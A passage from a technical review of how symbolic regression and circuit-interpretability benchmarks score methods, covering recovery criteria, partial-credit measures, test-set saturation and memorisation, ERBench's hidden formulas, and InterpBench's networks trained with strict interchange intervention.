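Under this procedure, the recovery rate of PySR's search engine rose from 26.7% in Matsubara and colleagues' tests to 44.7%. TiSR, a program that Martinek helped develop, reached 69.4%. The lists alone can't account for the increase, because Martinek also changed the search settings and capped the length of candidate formulas at 50% above that of the true one. The cap gives the program information that no scientist would have, and Martinek acknowledges that it introduces some bias. The method also suits only noise-free data, because noise would usually push a correct formula's constants outside such a narrow error limit.

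Other benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) asks GPT-4o whether two equations for a surface are equivalent, because the same surface can have many equations. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) first removes the fitted constants, then collects ten independent verdicts on each pair from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. People settle any case where the verdicts are not unanimous. This method handles unfamiliar forms and rounding well, but if the model makes the same mistake ten times, no person will look at the case. Removing the constants also means that a cooling law with the wrong rate gets full marks.

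Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, grade answers in three tiers instead of marking them right or wrong. Their system uses language-model agents that run their own experiments on the data before submitting a formula. They tested it and four other methods on 12 synthetic problems, with one run per problem.

An answer is exact if some choice of its constants makes it equal the true formula. Whole-number exponents count as part of the structure, so x does not match x³. The middle tier is for answers that contain every term of the true formula, however small, plus negligible extra terms. An extra term is negligible if removing it changes the output by less than a thousandth of the target's standard deviation on the training data. In both tiers, the formula must also match the target to within that threshold at every training point, with and without the extra terms. Any other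 answer counts as not recovered, including one with the right structure but bad constants.

AgenticEvolve found 6 of the 12 formulas exactly, and a version without experiments found 5, so counting only exact matches would have made the experiments seem almost useless. When formulas that are correct apart from negligible extra terms also count, the totals are 11 and 6.

The extra terms often come from quirks of the procedure. In five problems, AgenticEvolve found the exact formula, but the rule for choosing a final answer selected a longer one. For a chemistry problem, the exact formula had 10 nodes (operators, variables and constants) and an error of 2.126 × 10⁻¹⁵, while the chosen one had 16 nodes and an error of 2.123 × 10⁻¹⁵. In another problem, a rival system, SR-Scientist, added a term that corrected for rounded time values in the data file.

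The tiers also exclude formulas that are accurate but wrong. On a materials problem, AgenticEvolve and SR-Scientist both returned a formula with the wrong structure, yet its error was about 10⁻¹² of the target's variance, even on test data from outside the training range. The true formula has an exponential factor that varies by only 1.2% over the data, and a combination of powers approximates it almost perfectly. Peng and colleagues conclude that the factor can't be identified from the data at their tolerance.

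### Partial credit

If nearly every answer is wrong, a recovery rate can't say which method came closest. ERBench therefore also reports two measures of partial credit.

The Jaccard index is the number of subexpressions the two formulas share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. For example, the formula (x + y)z contains five subexpressions: x, y, z, x + y and the whole formula. The wrong answer (x + y) + z also contains the first four, but its fifth is the whole of (x + y) + z. The two formulas therefore share four of six distinct subexpressions, and the index is 4/6, or about 0.67.

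The edit distance is the smallest number of nodes that one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one expression tree into the other. Here the distance is 1, because changing × to + is enough. Kahlmeyer and colleagues divide this distance by the combined size of the two trees. Each tree has five nodes, so the normalized distance is 1/10, where 0 means the trees are identical.

The table shows the results of these measures for the four earlier answers, with the formulas exactly as written. The R² values and AgenticEvolve tiers are for independent x, y and z, each uniform between −3 and 3.

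| Answer when the truth is (x + y)z | R² | Recovered in ERBench | AgenticEvolve tier | Jaccard index | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz + yz | 1 | Yes | Exact | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| (x + y)z + 3 | 0.5 | Yes | Not recovered | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| (x + y)z + 0.001 sin x | 0.99999997 | No | Negligible extra terms | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| (x + y) + z | −0.5 | No | Not recovered | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Edit distance ranks (x + y) + z best, though it predicts worse than always guessing the average, and ranks xz + yz worst, though it is correct. ERBench avoids penalizing correct answers like xz + yz where it can by putting both trees into a standard form before it counts edits, but that again depends on software recognizing equal formulas. A standard form doesn't help the nearly perfect answer with the sine term, because that term adds five nodes to a five-node formula. Both measures rank this answer below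 the wrong law.

Matsubara and colleagues normalize their edit distance, which is older than ERBench's, in a different way. They replace every constant with the same symbol, so only the structure counts, and compute

min(1, edits / size of the true tree).

If an answer's tree has at least twice as many nodes as the true tree, matching the two requires deleting at least as many nodes as the true tree has. The answer therefore gets the worst possible score, even if it contains the entire true formula. The answer with the sine term would score 1.

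ERBench tested its measure by asking 23 scientists, engineers and doctoral students to rate how close an answer was to the true equation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with edit distance (negative because a smaller distance is better) and almost zero with R². This is decent evidence that edit distance captures what people mean by similar equations. But the study used only problems on which the most accurate answer and the structurally closest answer were different, which puts R² at a disadvantage. Also, a formula that looks similar to the true equation isn't necessarily scientifically useful, as (x + y) + z shows.

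Edit distance can separate methods whose recovery rates are all close to zero. On the 50 hardest SRSD problems, no method recovered more than 4%, while average distances ranged from 0.79 for PySR to 0.99 for E2E. Small differences are harder to interpret. DSR's average on those problems improved from 0.84 to 0.80 after Matsubara and colleagues added irrelevant variables, which should have made the problems harder.

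### Why short wrong answers score well

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five symbolic regression programs on the hidden test set with default settings, and added ordinary linear regression as a baseline. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column shows the number of edits, not divided by the size of the trees.

| Method | Recovered | Jaccard index | Edits to reach the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
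| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

PySR is clearly ahead, but Kahlmeyer and colleagues' separate analysis on Feynman problems suggests that it fails on formulas with many operators. There, it recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13.

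The other rows are odd. Linear regression can only return a weighted sum of the variables, yet it nearly matches DSR on the Jaccard index and needs fewer edits than any program except PySR. But gplearn, the only other program to recover anything, needs the most edits.

Both measures favour short answers. Suppose the true formula has 12 distinct subexpressions. A linear formula with 5 might share only the three variables, for an index of 3/(12 + 5 − 3) = 0.21. A longer formula with 40 might share 5, including two real pieces of the law, but its index would be 5/(12 + 40 − 5) = 0.11, about half as high even though it contains more of the true formula.

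Edit counts behave similarly. If the true tree has 12 nodes, a single variable is at most 12 edits away, while a 40-node answer is at least 28 edits away. A program that returned only a variable would therefore score better than one that found the correct formula and then added a long correction that barely changed its values.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues recognize that the linear baseline benefits from being compact. They interpret its score as evidence that current methods have difficulty keeping formulas short and are good at fitting curves but poor at finding equations. The recovery column alone supports that view. The similar Jaccard scores of DSR and linear regression add little, since a linear formula would get some credit on almost any problem just for containing the variables.

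They also write that PySR's incorrect answers share half of their components with the truth on average, but its index of 0.49 includes the correct answers. If the 29% that it recovered scored 1, the rest averaged only

(0.49 − 0.29)/0.71 ≈ 0.28,

about the same as DSR. By this measure, PySR finds the whole formula much more often than DSR, but when it fails, it doesn't come noticeably closer.

*SymbolicArena* (2026) gives an equivalent formula a score of 1 and any other formula at most 0.5, so near misses can't outscore the same number of correct answers. A wrong formula's score depends on how similar its tree is to the correct one and how well the sets of variables and operators match. But the order among wrong answers hardly changes. With ERBench's edit distances, (x + y) + z would get 0.42, and (x + y)z + 0.001 sin x would get 0.41.

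## Public test sets: saturation, memorised equations and hidden answers

A benchmark can have a sound scoring rule and still stop measuring discovery. The problems may become so easy that every good program solves nearly all of them. Developers may tune their programs, knowingly or not, to fit publicly available answers. A language model trained on text containing the equations may recall them without using the data.

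### When the problems become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the leading methods score too high for it to separate them. The Feynman problems are close to this point, at least without noise. The best method in SRBench's 2021 results recovered 55.8% of them. Ling, Cun and Chen (2026), in *InsightSR*, report exact recovery of 95% on a set of 100 Feynman equations, which leaves at most five points for a better program to gain. In their program, a language model suggests starting formulas and new variables, such as squares and sines of the original ones, and PySR does the search.

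The same problems are still hard when noise is added. Without noise, InsightSR's predictions were within 10% of the target on 97% of the problems, but this fell to 68% at a noise level of 0.01 and 37% at 0.05. Some interpretability methods already score almost perfectly on planted circuits, and it is similarly unclear whether that test is no longer useful or only needs harder conditions.

*Call for Action*, the 2025 revision of SRBench, removed easy problems from the datasets without a known formula. The SRBench team dropped a dataset if every method from the 2021 edition had an R² above 0.99 on it, or if plain linear regression did. About half of the original datasets in this group came from one artificial family, the Friedman problems, which biased the results, so the team capped that family at a quarter of the new selection. To choose among the remaining datasets, they described each one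 by its size and by how well each method had done on it, grouped similar datasets into 12 clusters, and kept the one nearest the centre of each cluster.

Another 12 datasets come from scientific relationships such as Kepler's and Hubble's laws. The revised benchmark therefore has 24 datasets instead of 252, but it covers 25 methods instead of 14, with 30 runs per dataset instead of 10. Running the whole benchmark on a single processor core would take almost two years.

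The R² filter is lenient, because it would keep a dataset that 13 of the 14 original methods fit almost perfectly if the last one did not. The team used it only for this selection. The paper proposes a rule for retiring methods in future, but none for retiring problems that new methods have mastered. A method would leave the benchmark if nobody actively maintains its code and it is not on the Pareto front for any dataset without a known formula. A method is on the Pareto front if no other method found a formula that is more accurate without being longer, or shorter without being less accurate.

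The main result was that no method was best on every dataset. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, all forms of genetic programming, had some of the highest overall scores on the datasets without a known formula, but several methods that did poorly overall were the best on individual datasets. These scores use each method's best of 30 runs on each dataset, as judged on the test data, so they show best-case performance.

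On the *SRBench* website, Cava Lab now asks researchers to choose baselines for new papers from the 2025 results rather than the 2021 tables. Many papers from 2026 still use the Feynman problems, probably because the 2025 revision has so few equations to recover.

### Real measurements and predictive accuracy

Seven of the 12 scientific datasets contain real measurements, and the other five are simulated with 1% to 20% noise. The SRBench team chose the datasets because they are small and no benchmark designer picked the distribution of their data. Kepler's dataset, for example, has six rows, one for each planet known at the time.

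Only one method, ITEA, retrieved an accepted law, the relation Henrietta Leavitt discovered between the brightness of certain pulsating stars and the logarithm of their period, P. This was an easy case. The paper gives the answer as −0.94 log P and counts three nodes in it, so the logarithm must already have been a variable in the data, and ITEA only had to find a straight line.

For Kepler's data, the paper lists the formula 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the rescaled size of the orbit. Its R² rounds to 1.00, but with a quarter of the data held out, that score depends on at most two planets. The formula also levels off for large orbits, whereas the period in Kepler's law keeps growing. The paper presents it as the closest to Kepler's law because it measures closeness by accuracy and length, not by structure.

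Kahlmeyer and colleagues object that the revision focuses on ranking methods by predictive accuracy. Half of the datasets have no known correct formula, so there is no alternative for them. For the other half, the Kepler example supports the objection, and noisy data strengthens it. The accepted law does not reach an R² of 1 on Hubble's measurements, so a longer formula can score higher by fitting the measurement errors, as the SRBench team points out.

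Real measurements test whether a method can cope with few data points and messy errors, which ERBench's generated data cannot fully imitate. But when 25 methods together recover only one law, the results can't show which method is best at finding laws. A large set of known equations is more useful for that, provided the equations are new to the methods.

### Equations that language models have read

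*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of memorisation by repeatedly asking a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, for formulas that solve the Feynman problems. The error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests the model was recalling the formulas rather than working towards them. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) avoids SRBench and SRSD for this reason.

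LLM-SRBench has two parts. The first, LSR-Transform, rearranges Feynman equations into less familiar forms. Take the formula for the mass of a moving object,

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where m₀ is its mass at rest, v its speed and c the speed of light. Solving for the speed gives

v = c √(1 − m₀²/m²),

which describes the same physics but appears less often in textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues picked an input variable in each equation, used SymPy to solve for it, and kept the result if there was an exact solution. They removed data points for which the new formula was undefined, and GPT-4o wrote a new description of the problem. They also kept the formulas within the original range of lengths and excluded any that a language model could produce without data. This left 111 problems.

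The second part, LSR-Synth, mixes textbook terms with invented ones. One problem concerns the rate at which the concentration A of a chemical changes:

dA/dt = −kA² + k₂A² / (1 + βA⁴).

The first term is standard chemistry, and the second is made up. GPT-4o proposed both kinds of term and judged whether each combination was new. A numerical solver checked that the equation had a solution, and two experts checked that it was plausible. The paper reports 128 such problems in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, though later papers report 129.

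Rearranging an equation makes recall harder but does not rule it out. When Shojaee and colleagues gave language models the descriptions without data, the best one still found 7.2% of the transformed equations, but none of the invented ones outside physics. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) uses only LSR-Synth because transformed equations may retain clues from a model's training. A model that has memorised the original formula and is good at algebra can rearrange it, so the protection probably gets weaker as models improve.

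Shojaee and colleagues also found that methods did worse on transformed equations than on original ones of the same length. Memorisation could explain this, but the transformed problems also seem to be inherently harder. *SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested PySR, which contains no language model and can't have memorised anything. The share of problems on which PySR's predictions stayed within a set error fell from 63.9% on the Feynman equations to 34.2% on the transformed ones. For the paper's own system, a language model trained to find equations, the share fell less, from 64.7% to 41.4%. A language model's lower score on LSR-Transform therefore doesn't measure how much it had memorised.

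### Scores on LLM-SRBench since its release

Shojaee and colleagues measured recovery by asking GPT-4o whether an answer had the same structure as the true equation, ignoring the constants. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 cases. Their best reported scores were 31.5% on LSR-Transform and 28.1% on LSR-Synth, but the second figure covers only the 25 materials problems. Across all four fields, the best system was LLM-SR, which averaged about 13.5%. In LLM-SR, a language model writes candidate formulas as short programs and an optimiser fits their constants.

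The table compares the best scores at release with scores from 2026. The LSR-Synth figures are averages over all the problems.

| Problems | What counts as success | Best at release | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | Same structure | 31.5% (LLM-SR) | 42.3% (KeplerAgent) |
| LSR-Transform | Predictions within 10% | 50.5% (LaSR) | 80.2% (InsightSR) |
| LSR-Synth | Same structure | 13.5% (LLM-SR) | 12.7% (HarnessSR) |
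| LSR-Synth | Predictions within 10% | 58% (LLM-SR) | 60% (InsightSR) |

*Think like a Scientist* (2026) bases KeplerAgent's score on the most accurate of three runs on each problem. With one run, KeplerAgent scored 35.1%, less than PySR's 37.8%. PySR also scored higher than every language-model system in the original paper, so a good score on LSR-Transform doesn't require scientific knowledge.

In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, HarnessSR scored more than twice as high as LLM-SR, which scored only about 5% under the same conditions. HarnessSR's score looks low compared with earlier results, but the paper used a different judge and different language models.

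Judges are a large source of uncertainty when scores are this low. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of all answers, those errors would make up half of a 10% score. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found that language-model judges often altered the constants in the true equation, and added an instruction to prevent this. With GPT-5 as the judge, symbolic accuracy was below 10%.

The accuracy scores are also hard to compare. Shojaee and colleagues print a formula that requires every prediction to be within the tolerance, but *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that the benchmark's protocol first discards the worst 5% of predictions. That paper's main results also average performance on training and validation data.

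Measured by R², LSR-Synth's 129 problems were saturated from the start, but they remain a hard test of equation recovery. At release, LLM-SR's average errors already corresponded to an R² above 0.999 in all four fields. In *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026), PySR ran for 30 minutes per problem and reached an R² of at least 0.99 on 99% of the problems, or 70% on test data from outside the training range. Yet in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, PySR found the right structure for only 5.2%. The two papers ran PySR with different settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) also warns that better numerical accuracy on these problems does not directly imply better recovery.

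The structure scores come from small or older language models, such as GPT-4o-mini and open models with 20 to 35 billion parameters. Stronger models may do much better. The equations have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of fixed test sets, which can enter training data even if every problem was unpublished at first.

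### ERBench's hidden formulas

Published answers are also a problem for programs without a language model. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that nobody could compare new methods fairly once SRBench's problems were public. This can happen even if developers don't cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a program, each of which recovers half of all formulas of a certain kind. On a sample of 100 problems, each version's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59%, and the developer will naturally publish that version.

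ERBench therefore keeps its 1,000 test formulas secret, along with the procedure that generated them, and publishes a separate set for development. A test works as follows:

1. A user requests the problems. The website creates a request code, draws new data points from the formulas, and uses the code to shuffle the order of the problems, the rows in each dataset and the columns of input variables.
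2. The user receives the data and the code, and runs a program on them on their own computer.
3. The user sends back the program's formulas with the code.
4. The website recreates the shuffled versions of the true formulas from the code and compares the answers with them. It returns only average scores over the whole set, and the code stops working.

Without these precautions, a user could change one answer at a time, resubmit, and see whether the average rose. Shuffling makes it harder to reuse old answers, because a formula that is x₂ − x₁ in one request may be x₁ − x₂ in the next.

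Users can still submit 20 versions of a program and keep the best, but they gain less from it. With 1,000 problems, the chance error in the earlier example is about 1.6 points, so the best version would score about 53% instead of 59%.

The secrecy is also incomplete, and it protects the harder formulas much better than the easy ones. If the data are clean, a short formula that fits them exactly is almost certainly right, so the user doesn't need the website to confirm it. PySR is free to download and recovers 29% of the test formulas, so anyone can recover roughly 290 of them.

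### Difficulty settings

ERBench varies the number of variables, operators and data points in its problems, as well as the range, distribution and noise level of the data, so developers can see where a program begins to fail. Kahlmeyer and colleagues demonstrated this analysis with PySR on the public Feynman problems because users can't break down their results on the hidden set.

Recovery depended most on the number of operators, falling from nearly perfect at one to three operators to almost zero above 13. It was up to about 10% higher when the data points were spread evenly than when they were in irregular clusters. Recovery also fell steadily as noise increased and rose steadily with more data.

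The recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems, and a designer could give PySR almost any score between 0% and 100% by choosing the lengths of the formulas. Its 29% on the hidden set is useful for comparing it with other programs on the same set, but does not show how often PySR would find an unknown law.

The ERBench team can also counter saturation by generating longer formulas once programs reliably recover the current ones. The synthetic formulas in the public set have 4 to 15 operators. The team left out any that linear regression could fit with an R² above 0.999, a filter much like SRBench's.

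### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check ERBench's hidden test set for mistakes. Matsubara and colleagues could find the duplicates among the Feynman problems only because those problems were public. Kahlmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may favour some types of algorithm, and recommend the public set for detailed studies.

Average scores also hide marking errors. For example, ERBench's numerical check can reject a correct answer, and users can't notice and report the mistake unless they see the individual verdicts.

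Benchmarks with public problems don't always publish the results for each problem. *AutoSR* (2026) recovered all six LSR-Transform equations it was tested on, but could not compare its results with those of earlier systems on each equation, because the LLM-SRBench paper had released only their overall results.

ERBench also can't verify that a program worked unaided, because users run the programs themselves. The website records the time between request and submission, but users have different computers, so these times are only a rough guide to a program's speed. Users receive numbers without a scientific description, so the test can't show whether a program uses background knowledge well, which is one of the things LLM-SRBench was designed to test.

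Publishing each hidden test set once it is replaced would let outsiders find errors in it, but only after its scores had been in use for some time.

A similar procedure could work for planted circuits. A tester could release a network's weights, keep the circuit secret, and reorder the attention heads within each layer for every request, which doesn't change the network's output. But secrecy would be riskier than it is for ERBench, whose answer key is correct by construction because the data come directly from its formulas. A network trained to contain a circuit might compute its answers partly in some other way, and outsiders could not discover the discrepancy without seeing the key.

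## InterpBench: training transformers to contain a chosen circuit

An interpretability benchmark needs a network that computes its outputs the way the answer key describes. Researchers can write the network's weights directly, which guarantees that the key is correct but makes the network unrealistic. They can also train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, which produces a more realistic network, but then they have to check that it learned that algorithm.

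### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs in the RASP language into transformer weights. RASP's operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some change the value at each input position separately, as a feed-forward block does. Others average the values from selected positions, as an attention head does.

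One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. It marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a feed-forward block does the marking and an attention head does the averaging. Of the 14 numbers the network stores for each position, 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

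Anyone who knows where to look can read the algorithm off those numbers. This is rarely possible in trained networks, which tend to pack many features into overlapping directions. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions and leaves most weights at zero. Lindner and colleagues share Gupta and colleagues' concern that a method might depend on this tidy structure, and recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

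They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to store their variables in fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions per position as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but it seemed to store each item's destination as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible destination. The original program therefore no longer exactly described the network, even though the training could only change how the network compressed its variables.

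### Interchange intervention training

Gupta and colleagues also start from compiled programs, but they train new networks to follow them. Their method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*.

An interchange intervention is a resampling ablation. While the network processes one input (the base), the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one it has on another input (the source). The researcher then makes the matching swap in the program, giving one variable the value it has on the source. If the component plays the same role as the variable, the network's output should still match the program's.

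Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The program copies the inputs into two variables, V₁ and V₂, and checks whether both are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network's two components compute

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right.

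Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap the first component. In the program, V₁ becomes true and V₂ stays true, so the output is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5. Their sum is 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Without swaps, the network's output is always correct, but h₁ does not match V₁ because it needs a small contribution from the second input. Across both components and all pairs of inputs, the network and the program agree on 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%. After one training step on a swap of this kind, they agree on all 32.

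IIT repeats such steps with many pairs of inputs. Let P(b, s, V) be the program's output on base b after variable V takes its value from source s. Let N(b, s, C) be the network's output after the same swap in C, the component assigned to V. The loss that training tries to minimize is

L = Σ ℓ(N(b, s, C), P(b, s, V)),

where ℓ is a penalty for a mismatch, such as the squared difference, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. If the loss is zero, every swap in an assigned component has the effect that the program predicts.

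### The strictness loss

A network can reach zero loss while computing part of its output outside the chosen circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. If the circuit component contributes 3x and the other two contribute x + 2 and −x, the contributions add up to 3x + 2, so the network's output is always correct.

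With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the circuit component gives 15 + 3 − 1 = 17, which matches the program's output of 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. But swapping the component that contributes x + 2 gives 3 + 7 − 1 = 9 instead of 5, so that component also affects the output. IIT doesn't detect this effect because it never intervenes on components outside the circuit.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a second loss for those components:

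L_strict = Σ ℓ(N(b, s, U), y(b)),

where U is a component outside the circuit and y(b) is the correct answer for the base. In the example, the network would pay a penalty for answering 9 instead of 5. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs for tasks such as removing repeated words or detecting spam by its keywords, and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from a collection called TracrBench. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with the usual one or two in compiled networks, so that some heads can stay outside the circuit. InterpBench assigns each attention step in a program to a random head in the matching layer.

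The resulting weights look much more natural than Tracr's. For the letter-counting task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distribution in one layer of each network with that of an ordinarily trained network, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The SIIT network scored 0.16 and the Tracr network scored 6.87.

### Whether the planted circuit is the whole mechanism

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they scored 100% on two measures on validation data. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps inside the circuit after which the network and the program agree. The second, a strict version of the first, is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the network's output unchanged. Both measures use the same kinds of swap as the training, so the team also tested the networks with mean and zero ablation on one component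 at a time.

Mean ablation clearly separated the circuit from the other components in nearly every network. Ablating a component outside the circuit never changed more than 9% of the answers, and in 14 of the 16 networks it never changed more than about 1%. Ablating a component inside the circuit usually changed far more. One exception was in the network that copies its input, where the answer key includes a component whose ablation has no measurable effect. A method that looks for causal effects would lose points for leaving that component out.

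With zero ablation, by contrast, at least one outside component changed more than 1% of the answers in half of the networks. The effect was largest in a network that compares how many brackets have opened and closed so far, where half of the outside components each changed at least 75% of the answers.

A component that always contributes the same amount could cause this. If a component outside the circuit adds the 2 in 3x + 2, swapping its activation or replacing it with the average changes nothing, so the strictness loss never penalizes it. But setting the activation to zero makes every answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large effects varied little from input to input, though they could not explain a few others.

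They also point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The spam detector supports this view, since zeroing the components in its circuit had no effect, while replacing them with their averages changed 22% of the answers. Even so, the result means that the key lists only the components that carry information about the input, rather than everything the network needs to produce its output. A method that relies on zero ablation could therefore lose points for finding a component that matters.

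A harder test is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once, as researchers do when they measure faithfulness. Replacing all the outside components with their averages lowered accuracy below 90% in 9 of the 16 networks, including to zero in the letter-counting network. Accuracy stayed at 100% in only two. If the outside components were constant, the replacement would have made no difference.

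Gupta and colleagues give two reasons: replacing many activations at once is a drastic intervention, and they counted any error of 0.05 or more as wrong on tasks with numerical answers. They note that 98.9% of the letter-counting network's answers were within 0.5 of the original ones. But the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would do at least as well. The strict tolerance also can't explain failures on classification tasks, such as the copying network's drop to 63%.

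One reason may be that the strictness loss swapped only one outside component at a time. If two components can each do the same job, swapping either one has no effect because the other still works. Small effects can also add up. For 69 networks added later, Gupta and colleagues gave each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped at every training step, which discourages such backups. But their comparison of interpretability methods uses the 16 older networks, whose keys are probably incomplete. This also matters for later studies that use InterpBench to test faithfulness scores.

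Circuits that people have found by hand in ordinary models are even less certain. When Gupta and colleagues swapped activations in GPT-2, some components outside the published IOI circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Swapping the first feed-forward block, which the original analysis did not cover, changed 99.9% of the answers.

### Scoring a ranked list of edges

Most circuit-finding methods give every edge a score and keep the edges above some threshold. A lower threshold returns more of the true circuit but also more false edges. To avoid choosing a threshold, Gupta and colleagues compare methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

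Suppose a method gives the three true edges scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three false edges 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each true edge with each false one gives nine pairs. The true edge with 0.9 scores higher than all three false ones, the one with 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one with 0.2 scores higher than one. The method ranks the true edge higher in 6 of the 9 pairs, so its AUROC is about 0.67. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

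A method can have a high AUROC and still produce a poor circuit if false edges greatly outnumber true ones. If it ranks 50 of 1,000 false edges above all 10 true edges and the other 950 below them, its AUROC is 0.95. But recovering all 10 true edges means accepting at least 50 false ones. A high R² can similarly accompany a mostly wrong answer. AUROC also scores the ranking without requiring a cutoff, whereas a researcher studying an unknown network has to choose one.

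### Five methods on 16 networks

Gupta and colleagues tested three approaches, two of them in two versions:

- Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output. It ablates one edge at a time and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating every edge at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a signal changes slightly. A version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the original signal and its replacement.
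- Subnetwork probing (SP) learns which parts of the network to keep. It rewards a close match to the full network's output and penalizes every part it keeps. One version selects components (nodes), the other edges.

The methods can treat an attention head's queries, keys and values as separate parts (roughly, what the head looks for, what it matches against and what it passes on). SIIT only controls whole heads, so InterpBench merged these parts before scoring.

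The table compares ACDC's AUROC with every other method's. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Node-level SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

On InterpBench, ACDC clearly beats node-level SP and plain EAP. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023), which introduced ACDC, found little difference between ACDC and SP, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery", which introduced EAP, reported that EAP beat ACDC. Testing on known circuits therefore changed the ranking, at least for these small networks.

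The other two comparisons are less clear. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than edge-level SP, but the effect size of 0.54 is below 0.56, their own threshold for a small effect. They also write that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference is not statistically significant, but a test on only 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference.

The p-values also don't seem to come from the test that the paper names, which treats the two methods' scores as unrelated samples. For node-level SP, that test would give about 0.02. The printed values fit a paired test, which compares the methods on each network. A paired test is a sensible choice, and it explains how a tiny but consistent difference from edge-level SP can be significant.

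However, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC on a network that checks whether words have an odd or even number of letters, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran EAP and EAP-IG on the same 16 networks and the IOI network. They counted the errors in each returned circuit, meaning missing or extra edges. EAP-IG averaged 2.98 errors and EAP 3.61, so EAP-IG was again ahead, but by less than one edge per circuit. Missing edges made up 75% of the errors for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP.

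### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues suspect that their training put some methods at a disadvantage. They found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained them to 100% on both intervention measures. Small changes can barely improve a network that already gives the right output after every swap. SP and EAP rely on gradients, while ACDC doesn't need them because it ablates edges directly.

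EAP estimates the effect of replacing a signal a with a′ as

(a′ − a) × (gradient at a).

Suppose the output depends on the signal a through max(0, a − 1), which is flat up to a = 1 and rises with slope 1 after that. Replacing a = 0 with a′ = 3 raises the output by 2. But the gradient at 0 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect and ranks the edge last. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so it averages 2/3. With enough points along the way, EAP-IG estimates 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. This could explain why EAP-IG does well on networks where plain EAP fails.

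Small gradients alone cannot explain EAP's result, however, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change EAP's ranking of the edges or its AUROC. The gradients must be less accurate for some edges than for others, as in the example. Even a uniform reduction could hurt SP, because it weighs the gradients against its penalty for keeping parts, although Gupta and colleagues did try a range of penalties. Training the same circuits to slightly less than 100% and repeating the comparison would help test their suspicion.

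### Do the results transfer to large models?

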